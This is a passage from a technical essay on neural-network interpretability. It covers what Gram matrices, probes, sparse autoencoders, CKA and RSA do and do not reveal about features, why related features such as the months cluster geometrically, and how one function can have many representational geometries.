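For example, suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions, and each equals 1 on 5% of inputs, −1 on another 5%, and 0 otherwise. The variance is 0.1 in every direction, so covariance can't identify the features' directions. But the excess kurtosis is 7 along either feature's direction and only 3.5 halfway between them, so searching for the directions with the largest excess kurtosis finds the features.

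The method fails for Gaussian features, because rotating a set of independent Gaussian values of equal variance produces another such set. If the features are independent and none is Gaussian, the data determine their directions up to order, sign and scale, according to a theorem that Forré presents. This holds even in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. Full independence is the hardest assumption to meet, since features such as "is a recipe" and "mentions an oven" clearly depend on each other.

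### What probes and SAEs need

Since K loses only the orientation of the data, any method whose output is unaffected by rotation can work from K alone. This includes ridge probes, which are linear probes with a penalty on the size of their weights. For labels y, a ridge probe chooses w to minimize ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The two forms are equal because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(K + λI). The fitted predictions are therefore

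Xw = K(K + λI)⁻¹y,

which contains X only through K.

If we label request C as harmful (1) and requests A and B as harmless (0), and set λ = 1, then (K + I)⁻¹y is (−0.2, −0.15, 0.15). Multiplying this by K gives predictions of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.85. This fits a harmfulness probe without using the coordinates of any activation. To score a new request, we multiply its inner products with A, B and C by −0.2, −0.15 and 0.15 respectively and add the results. A probe with an L1 penalty, which favours using only a few neurons, can't be fitted this way because rotating the activations preserves their inner products but changes the sum of the absolute weights.

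SAEs depend on K in the same sense. If we rotate every activation x together with the encoder vectors eᵢ, directions dᵢ and constant vector c, the products eᵢ·x stay the same, so each latent has the same activation. The squared error doesn't change because the reconstruction rotates with x, and rotation preserves the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in the L1 penalty. Every solution for the original data therefore has a counterpart for the rotated data with the same loss and latent activations. A researcher who had only K could rebuild the activations up to rotation, train an SAE on them, and get latents that fire on the same inputs as those of an SAE trained on the original activations.

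This result describes the objective and isn't a practical method. Nelson's group, discussed below, trained each language-model SAE on 512 million tokens, for which K would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. Rotating the activations can also change an actual training run, because the popular optimizer Adam rescales each coordinate separately. With plain gradient descent, rotation leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged if the initial weights have no preferred direction, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

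In principle, an SAE therefore loses nothing by working from K, but there may be more than one solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two SAEs must learn nearly the same directions and latent activations. Reconstruction error must be low, and latents must occur in varied enough combinations. For the latents active on any two inputs taken together, every weighted sum of their directions must also have about the same norm as its vector of coefficients. The cooking example doesn't meet this last condition, because requests A and C together use all three directions, and 0.6 × cooking + 0.8 × question − 1 × harmful equals zero. This is also why two different codes rebuilt request B exactly.

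Other proofs also depend on sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes a limit on the number of features per input, and its result covers cases where features outnumber dimensions and the number of features is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE fully recovers the features in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature.

Real SAEs probably do not meet such conditions. Nelson and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with different seeds on Pythia 160M and matched their latents. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on the same token had an overlap (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of only 0.40. They then allowed negative latent activations, penalized overlap between directions, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. On artificial data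 with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, these changes raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia, the same design had an overlap of 0.375, slightly worse than the ordinary SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this result to optimization, since the new design reconstructed Pythia's activations better than any other they tried. Another explanation may be that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of a few fixed directions.

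### Same covariance, high CKA, different features

A small example shows how much a covariance matrix or a CKA score can leave out. Dataset A has the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each taken twice. Dataset B has eight points spaced 45° apart on the unit circle, starting at (1, 0). In angular order, A's points at 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° and so on are paired with B's at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and so on.

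| | Data A | Data B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | I/2 | I/2 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Values in the Gram matrix | −1, 0, 1 | −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1 |
| Points with one active axis, for the best pair of perpendicular axes | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Excess kurtosis at 0° and at 45° | −1 and −2 | −1.5 and −1.5 |

We can compute linear CKA with an identity from Kornblith and colleagues. The sum of the products of matching entries in two Gram matrices equals the sum of squared entries in AᵀB, which compares coordinates instead of inputs. Here AᵀB is 2(I + R), where R is a 45° rotation, so its squared entries sum to 16 + 16 cos 45° ≈ 27.3. The sum is 32 for each dataset compared with itself, so CKA is 27.3/32 ≈ 0.854.

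The score is high, but only A has the structure that sparse coding is designed to find, with one active axis per input. The full Gram matrices do show the difference, because all of A's inner products are −1, 0 or 1, so its points must lie on two perpendicular lines. An SAE with eight latents could still give each point in B its own latent, an extreme case of shattering.

Higher-order statistics alone do not determine the feature directions in data A, because the result also depends on whether we want features to be independent or sparse. Along the two diagonals, the points are (±0.71, ±0.71), and all four combinations of signs are equally common, so the diagonal coordinates are independent and ICA returns the diagonals. Sparse coding returns the original axes, because the absolute coordinates of each point sum to 1 along those axes and to 1.41 along the diagonals. Both methods use information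 that the covariance lacks, but the directions they return differ by 45°.

### What a CKA score implies about decoding

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains what a score such as 0.854 measures. A target z assigns one number to each input, such as a harmfulness label. Each network has a linear readout that best matches z under some penalty on the readout's weights. The inner product of the two networks' readouts is zᵀK_A K_B z, where K_A and K_B are centred Gram matrices adjusted for the penalty. Averaging over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs gives the sum of products of matching entries in K_A and K_B. Normalizing this average gives linear CKA if the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, or the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) if it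 depends on the variance of the readout.

In the example, the two measures give the same value. The best rotation of B leaves each point 22.5° from its partner in A, and cos² 22.5° is 0.854. Linear regression on B can therefore recover 85.4% of the variance of any target that is a linear function of A. But whether an input has one active axis or two is not a linear function of either dataset, so the score can be high even though the sparse structure differs.

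Averaging over targets also hides failures on particular ones. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated directions with variances of 1 and 0.01, and another has only the larger one. Their CKA is 0.99995. If the smaller direction encoded whether an input is harmful, a probe for harmfulness would work on the first network and fail completely on the second. Random targets are also unrealistic, since similar inputs usually have similar labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could fix the target and compare readouts for that target alone. For safety work, this seems more useful than a single score for the whole layer.

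The group also studied Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best rotation. It is a stricter test than the average difference between readouts. If the Procrustes distance is small, the average difference must be small too. But when the difference between the Gram matrices is spread over many dimensions, the geometry can differ substantially while the average readout hardly changes.

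### What is lost without the orientation

Intervening on a network's activations requires the original coordinates, which K alone does not determine. For example, the weight vector of the harmfulness probe above is w = (−0.05, 0.25) in the original coordinates and (0.14, −0.21) in the coordinates rebuilt from K. Both versions give the same predictions when applied to activations in their own coordinates. But the network computes with the original activations, and adding w to one of them raises the probe's score by 0.065, while adding the rebuilt vector lowers it by 0.060.

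Any explanation that refers to weights needs more information than the pairwise statistics K contain. The next layer's weights act on the original coordinates, which K doesn't determine, so K doesn't determine which of that layer's units respond to harmful requests. K also doesn't specify the coordinate axes on which functions such as ReLU act.

A researcher with access to the model can easily fix this. The formula w = Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y gives the weight vector as a weighted sum of recorded activations, in this case −0.2 times A's, −0.15 times B's and 0.15 times C's. K supplies the coefficients, so the researcher only needs to look up the activations. The loss is more serious if only the similarities are available, as when someone publishes a table of dissimilarities from a brain-imaging study.

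### Which metric is justified?

Weights that can undo a rotation of the activations can also undo any other invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Cain tested this by inserting such maps into small trained image classifiers and adjusting the next weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the similarities between activations changed. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about two of each input's ten nearest neighbours were replaced. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, a map that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of inputs.

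Cain concludes that cosine similarity is a property of the chosen coordinates, not of the function that the network computes. This is a problem for directions as well as for similarity tables:

| | After a rotation | After uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix and linear CKA | Same | Different |
| Cosine similarity between feature directions | Same | Different |
| Predictions of a ridge probe | Same | Different |
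| Predictions of a linear probe without a penalty | Same | Same |
| SAE objective, with weights adjusted to match | Same | Different |
| Feature values found by ICA | Same | Same |

An SAE measures its errors with ordinary Euclidean distance, so stretching a direction makes errors along it count more. The objection that similarity tables rely on an arbitrary metric therefore applies to SAE latents too. It doesn't apply to ICA, because statistical independence doesn't depend on distance.

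Cain proposes either whitening the activations first or using measures that invertible maps don't affect. Invertible maps can change CKA, although Cain expects it to be relatively stable. Kornblith and colleagues object to full invariance because, as they prove, a measure unaffected by every invertible map gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many coordinates as inputs. Whitening, for example, replaces S with the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix becomes UUᵀ. If the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as inputs, UUᵀ is also the identity, and every input is equally dissimilar to every other. Even with more inputs, whitening gives directions that contain mostly noise the same weight as all the others.

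Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale carries information, because gradient descent learns faster along directions with large variance and networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components. Normalization in many language models is another reason to prefer Euclidean distance. Llama models, for example, divide each activation vector by its root-mean-square size before each block uses it. Rotation doesn't change this size, but uneven stretching changes it by a different factor for each input, and no fixed set of weights can compensate for that. Cain's small classifiers had no such normalization, and Cain notes that it may restrict the choice of coordinates.

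*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the choice of similarity metric depend on which decoder will read the representation. Two networks may differ for a decoder that can only rotate activations but be identical for one that can apply any linear map. A metric for comparing what unrestricted linear probes can recover should therefore ignore stretching. Euclidean distance is better justified for comparing what ridge probes or SAEs will find, because those methods already use it. For a claim about the network itself, such as that it treats two concepts as similar, the evidence is stronger if the similarity remains after whitening on a large set of inputs.

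## Why related features lie close together

If an SAE rebuilt every activation exactly and all its latents had accurate labels, a researcher could explain a layer by listing its features and when each is active. According to a 2024 argument, even this list would leave something out. The test is whether someone else could build an equivalent layer from the explanation alone. With only the list, they would have to choose the feature directions more or less at random, so they would lose the order of the weekdays around their circle and the clusters that related topics form. Adding the SAE's directions would solve this, but those are a huge table of numbers that nobody understands, which is what the explanation was supposed to replace.

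A list of features could be supplemented with a table of correlations between them. One such table, the direction-overlap matrix, fixes the feature directions except for an overall rotation. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, though, this matrix has about 134 million distinct pairs and is no easier to understand than the directions themselves. The co-activation matrix is more promising, because we can often explain why two topics occur together in text. But it can explain the directions only if training links co-activation to direction.

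### Latents that fire together

In at least one language model, features that fire together tend to have similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They clustered the latents once by co-occurrence and once by the cosine similarity of their directions. The two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than shuffled ones did. A classifier could also predict a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. Latents for code and mathematics, for example, fired in the same documents and lay in the same part of the space.

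These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With so many latents, even a weak relationship could produce large numbers. Block size also matters, because latents for Monday and Tuesday may never fire on the same token but often fire in the same passage. This may be why Engels and colleagues found no interesting clusters when they counted co-activation token by token.

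### When interference helps

The usual account of superposition doesn't explain why related features would be close together. In that account, overlap between directions is harmful because an active feature adds a false signal to every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The network should therefore keep overlaps small and use a function such as ReLU to remove the remaining false signals. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can be useful when features are correlated.

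They study an autoencoder that compresses lists of words. Each input f has one entry per word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the word appears in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. The encoder turns the k entries into m numbers, h = Wf, where m is much smaller than k and column wᵢ of W is the direction for word i. The decoder uses the same weights again, so the rebuilt value for word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

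where the sum runs over all other words j. The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is interference from other words.

Take two words, "December" and "Christmas", that have to share one dimension, and set the constants bᵢ to zero. The network could give both words the same direction or give them opposite ones:

| | Same direction (0.71 and 0.71) | Opposite directions (1 and −1) |
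|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt values if both words appear | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rebuilt values if only "December" appears | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 2 |

The usual account gives the two words opposite directions, as in the earlier case of h = f₁ − f₂. If they share a direction instead, the network reconstructs each word's value as half its own value plus half the other's. This gives a lower average error than opposite directions if passages with both words are more than a quarter as common as passages with exactly one, but the network can no longer distinguish the two words. With more dimensions, directions can be close without being identical.

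The same thing happens with many words. Suppose the words are so strongly correlated that their values vary along only m independent directions. For an autoencoder without ReLU, Prieto and colleagues show that the interference on word i then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, exactly the part of fᵢ missing from the signal.

This solution also needs smaller weights. In the linear case, the best WᵀW is a projection onto the m main directions of variation in the data, so m of its eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest equal 0. The sum of squared weights in W equals the sum of these eigenvalues, which is m. If the network instead has to recover each word separately and filter out the interference, each word's direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum is about k. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore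 favours the solution that uses correlations.

### The months in WikiText

Prieto and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training data consisted of about 1.6 million blocks of text, each 20 lines or paragraphs long. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in a block, excluding common words such as "the". In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions and a ReLU, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components.

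The months already formed the same circle in the raw word lists, along the first two principal components of their twelve entries. In those lists, January appears with December and February more often than with August. Although no two months had perpendicular directions in the compressed vectors, a linear decoder could recover them with an R² of 0.98, so the ReLU was not needed to separate them.

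The feature for "Christmas" lay near those for the winter months. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed its value as only 0.2. In 81% of the validation passages that contained it, the other words brought this value closer to 1. Interference can therefore be useful, even when the network also has to filter some of it out. If all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel because the months are spread around the circle. If related words appear without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias bᵢ keep its value low.

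This structure is clearer when the network has fewer dimensions. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when the group added weight decay. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the directions formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs with six to ten, and became perpendicular with twelve. How often a feature occurs also matters. As the WikiText autoencoder grew, the directions for the months became perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still lay in order.

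### Why a circle?

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle for word embeddings. These are simple models that give each word one vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors is approximately log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is how often the words occur together and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance.

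The key assumption is translation symmetry, which means that this number depends only on the interval between two months. As a simpler case, take the four seasons, and suppose the number is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Up to rotation and reflection, the only vectors with these inner products are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the seasons form a square in calendar order.

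In the co-occurrence table for the twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval between months, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is larger if co-occurrence falls off more slowly. The largest waves have one cycle per year and give the circle, while faster ones add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they give an open curve. The same theory explains why linear probes can recover dates and locations from word vectors, since a few slow waves are enough to approximate a coordinate. If a probe finds a map in a language model, the map may therefore come from which place names occur together.

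Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in calendar order. Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also depend on the season, and their co-occurrences with the months remained. The removal changed only 144 of the 625 million entries in the co-occurrence table for the 25,000-word vocabulary, too few to disturb the table's main eigenvectors.

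This explanation answers the 2024 argument better than a table of correlations does, because it accounts for the positions of many words with one hidden variable that people understand, the time of year. The theory's predictions also fit the internal vectors of large language models, but the proofs cover only word embeddings, whose vectors don't change with context. In a language model, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer.

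A limited number of dimensions may not be the main reason related features lie close together in large models. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorize which points in a graph are connected. The vectors for the points came to reflect distances across the whole graph, even between points that never appeared together in training. This happened without a limit on dimensions, and even when a lookup table with unrelated vectors would have stored the connections just as compactly. In a simpler two-layer model, they traced the effect to training's tendency to favour the leading eigenvectors of the table of connections, but they leave open why it happens in transformers.

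### Agreement between training runs

If data statistics determine the geometry of features, networks trained from different seeds should have more similar geometries when their features are more strongly correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks that had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They trained ten networks for each condition, computed a table of cosine similarities between each network's class directions, and correlated the tables for all 45 pairs of networks in each condition. This is representational similarity analysis (RSA) applied to features instead of inputs.

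| Correlations between classes | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global, around a cycle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Correlations in pairs constrain only the angle within each pair, so they add little agreement in larger networks. Correlations in a cycle constrain the position of every class relative to the others.

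Stevinson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that features which are often active together move apart to avoid interfering, the opposite of constructive interference. The paired classes did become perpendicular. The difference probably comes from the task. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every word that is present, so evidence for "December" helps with "Christmas". A classifier has to choose one class, so two classes that are active together compete. Data statistics constrain the geometry in both cases, but related features lie close together only if that helps with the task.

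The agreement can also reflect which classes are hard to tell apart. Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly across seeds. Classifiers that instead started from a network pretrained on millions of images reached nearly 100% accuracy, and their classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied at random. The group attributes the agreement among the classifiers trained from scratch to pairs of classes that they all tended to confuse.

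### Finding groups in the whole table

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely appear together. Structural interference occurs when the features are related, like the days of the week. In the paper's example, five features share three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane.

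The direction-overlap matrix DᵀD contains these groups, but they are hard to see if the features are listed in a random order. The group therefore uses DDᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues and doesn't depend on the order. In the example it has an eigenvalue of 1.5 for each of the two dimensions of the plane and 2 for the axis, so its eigenspaces separate the two games. Ivanov and colleagues also measure the share of a dimension that feature i takes up as

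‖dᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. This is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails, which adds up to 3, the number of dimensions. They prove that whenever the shares add up to the number of dimensions, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs of toy models with 1,024 features, the shares came close to this total.

They checked this condition only in toy models. The eigenvalues can also fail to separate groups. If a second coin had its own perpendicular axis, its eigenvalue would also be 2, so the two coins would share an eigenspace. The eigenvalues don't distinguish structural from incidental interference either, because the artificial features of toy models form triangles too, although they have no meanings that could be related.

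### Structure in the data or in the computation?

If a circle of months comes from word counts, it is evidence about the text, but it doesn't show that the network uses the circle to compute anything. Geometry also isn't good evidence that a network represents a feature accurately. In the WikiText autoencoders, words with an R² below 0.3 still lay in sensible clusters, because the network had learned which words they occur with before it could recover them individually.

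Geometry can also arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to predict the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two were correlated. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities in a map. The group calls the features behind these shapes value-coding because they represent a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. A presence-coding feature represents whether something, such as a word, is present.

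These networks did depend on the geometry. When the group kept only the directions that encoded the values and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% for addition and from 98% to 93% for cities. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 3% for addition and 22% for cities.

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a structure matches the features' co-activation, which would suggest that it comes from the data. If the data contains no such correlations, the task must have produced the structure. A match is less conclusive, because the network may also have learned to use the structure it got from the data. In a language model, for example, the months are correlated and also needed for arithmetic.

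Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined this case in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a circle of months. To find the month six months after August, the model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. When the group copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. The sum appeared at layer 18 of 32, but the group could reliably find a circle for the answer at that token only from about layer 22. This is compatible with the earlier interventions on circles, which changed the starting day or month, because the circle can supply the starting point even if the model does the counting elsewhere.

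## Whether geometry or features reveal what a network computes

Llama 3.1 8B's activations arrange the months in a circle, but the circle is a poor guide to how the model does calendar arithmetic. Directions can also mislead, because later layers may not use a feature that a probe or an SAE finds. A description that tracks the function a network computes should change if and only if that function changes.

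### One function, many geometries

A made-up linear network with two hidden units shows how both descriptions can fail. Its inputs are a cat, a dog and a truck, and it should output 1 for an animal and 0 for a vehicle. The hidden activations are (1, s) for the cat, (1, −s) for the dog and (0, 0) for the truck, and the output weights are (1, 0). The output is therefore the first coordinate, which is correct for any value of s. But s changes the geometry. The cat and the dog have the same activations when s = 0, while at s = 3 the dog is closer to the truck than to the cat.

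If s is fixed at 1 and the output weights change to (0, 1), the outputs become 1, −1 and 0. The network now distinguishes cats from dogs instead of animals from vehicles, although no hidden activation has changed. Directions in the activations don't reveal which distinction the network computes either, because a probe on the original animal detector would separate cats from dogs perfectly even though the output gives that difference zero weight.

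Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that this double dissociation holds for two-layer linear networks in general. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden activation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. The hidden activations become Qh, and the inner product of two of them changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. If the activations span the hidden layer, the Gram matrix survives only when QᵀQ is the identity, which makes Q a rotation or reflection. Going from s = 1 to s = 3 is the case where Q stretches the second coordinate threefold. In the other direction, changing W₂ alone gives a new function with the same hidden geometry.

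Cain's experiments on image classifiers used the same kind of compensating map. Braun and colleagues describe every solution of a linear task, including those with extra activity that the output weights cancel. In a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, this left enough freedom to choose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. They also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and then reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

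The group then let linear networks drift randomly among weights that all solved their task, and compared pairs of the networks using RSA. When the solutions were unconstrained, the RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

### Essential and auxiliary geometry

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the result to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Their main example is XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It is easy to write down two ReLU networks that solve it:

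| Input (x₁, x₂) | Network P: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Network S: ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Output | first + second | first − 2 × second |

Network P gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activation and puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) farthest apart. Network S does the reverse. The squared distances in the two networks have a correlation of −0.92, so they would be near opposites under RSA. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks from random starting weights, they got six solutions in two families, and similarity tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

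Two networks can have different geometries even when they compute exactly the same function. P and S alone don't show this, because they agree on four inputs but are different functions. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, P outputs 0 and S outputs 1, so perhaps their geometries should differ. But adding both of S's neurons to P, with output weights of zero, leaves P's output unchanged for every possible input and still changes the correlation between its distances and S's from −0.92 to 0.98.

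This works because a Gram matrix is a sum with one term per neuron,

K = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where vⱼ lists neuron j's activations across the inputs. Theiss and colleagues split the sum in two. The essential part comes from features that the function cannot do without, and the auxiliary part comes from neurons whose contributions to the output are zero or cancel out. Every change of weights that they consider acts on the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by undoing one of these. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones keeps the output the same but multiplies that neuron's term in K by four. One can therefore make the auxiliary part as large as one likes.

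The range of possible RSA scores grows with the number of neurons, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If the test inputs outnumber the input dimensions by at most one, as is typical for images, a wide enough ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference table. For 100 images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

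### When geometry follows function

Training doesn't pick among these solutions at random, however. Weight decay favours solutions with small norms, and so does gradient descent from small starting weights. In the animal detector, suppose the first hidden coordinate of the cat and the dog is c and its output weight is 1/c. If each input has its own weight into each hidden unit, the sum of squared weights is

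2c² + 2s² + 1/c².

This is smallest when s = 0 and c² ≈ 0.71. The cat and the dog must then have the same activation, and only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer remains free.

Braun and colleagues prove that minimizing the norm in this way gives a unique similarity table in any two-layer linear network. Minimizing the size of the activations and output weights together also gives a unique table, but the two tables can differ. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore still get an imperfect RSA score if they minimize different quantities.

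Noise in the weights favours the second kind of solution. A small random change gives the animal detector's unused unit a nonzero output weight. This weight multiplies s, so a large s increases the error. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, because the extra error depends only on the product W₂W₁. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain the geometry either.

Theiss and colleagues find conditions under which the same holds for nonlinear networks. At the smallest weight norm, the auxiliary part disappears and the table weights each essential feature by its contribution to the output. All six of their XOR solutions meet these conditions, and adding neurons no longer changes their tables. But the table then depends on the function a network computes, and networks can solve the same task with different functions. The minimum-norm versions of P and S both solve XOR, yet their tables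 still have a correlation of −0.89.

This reply explains why RSA often gives sensible results, and the digit network's similarity table did reflect the digit classes before the group reshaped it. The reply is harder to apply to a large language model, because the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and a similarity table alone does not show whether the weights behind it have a small norm. Yamins and Nayebi prove that hard tasks force networks to match, but they assume that the networks have no redundant units, which rules out much of the freedom that produces auxiliary geometry. Theiss and colleagues point out that harder tasks need not narrow the range of geometries if models grow along with task difficulty.

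### What activations leave out

How a model will respond to further training is also outside what its activations determine. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, studies the output layer, where the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors: the activation a and the error e, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The inner product of two such gradients is

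(a·a′)(e·e′).

CKA and RSA depend only on activations. Suppose two tasks use the same pictures, and so have identical activations, but one has the labels "cat" and "dog" and the other "car" and "truck". If each task's probabilities cover only its own labels, the errors have no coordinate in common, so e·e′ is always zero and the two tasks update the output weights in perpendicular directions. CKA is still 1, as it would be for a task compared with itself. Sweeney proves that no measure based on activations alone can distinguish these cases. The same argument applies to comparisons of SAE latents, because an SAE also uses only activations.

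In a test with language models, the prompts were identical up to the answer and differed only in the label word. Activation similarity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A measure that included the errors identified it 66.7% of the time. The theorem concerns only the output layer, and Sweeney accepts that CKA can be informative elsewhere.

### Clear geometry with little effect

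These results show what could happen, but *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a case in an actual language model. The study used RSA to compare the activations for numbers from 4 to 20 with two theoretical tables of distances. In one, distance depended only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other added a jump between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. The table with the jump fit better in every layer the study counted as primary, in all six models. Llama 3 8B had this boundary in its geometry even though it could not reliably classify numbers as having one digit or two.

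Cacioli then trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest and moved Llama's activations along the probe's direction while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.621. The change was only 0.018 at layer 16, where the boundary was clear in the geometry, and 0.058 at layer 23, near the peak. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the most interpretable geometry are not the ones that contribute most to the comparison.

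The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The size of each edit was proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector, and a probe needs smaller weights where the two groups are farther apart. The edits may therefore have been weakest in the layers with the clearest geometry. Random edits of the same size also had less effect at layer 16 than at layer 5. The effect of the probe's direction fell from 70 times that of random edits to 11 times, a much smaller drop than in the raw effect. The study also tested only one model and one direction, and it did not edit the table of distances itself.

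Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found geometry that does track the output. They compared pairs of activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the models' next-token predictions. In late layers, activations at a small angle to each other led to similar predictions, while the activations' lengths had little relation to the predictions.

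They also steered the models on questions about months. Changing the activation at the starting month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing it at the last token worked in the last third. If the model had already used the input numbers by layer 23 of 32, this could explain why Cacioli's edits did little there, but it doesn't explain the result at layer 16. Which geometry matters seems to depend on the layer and the token, so a similarity table from one layer should come with a separate test of whether that layer still affects the answer.

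### Decodable features and features in use

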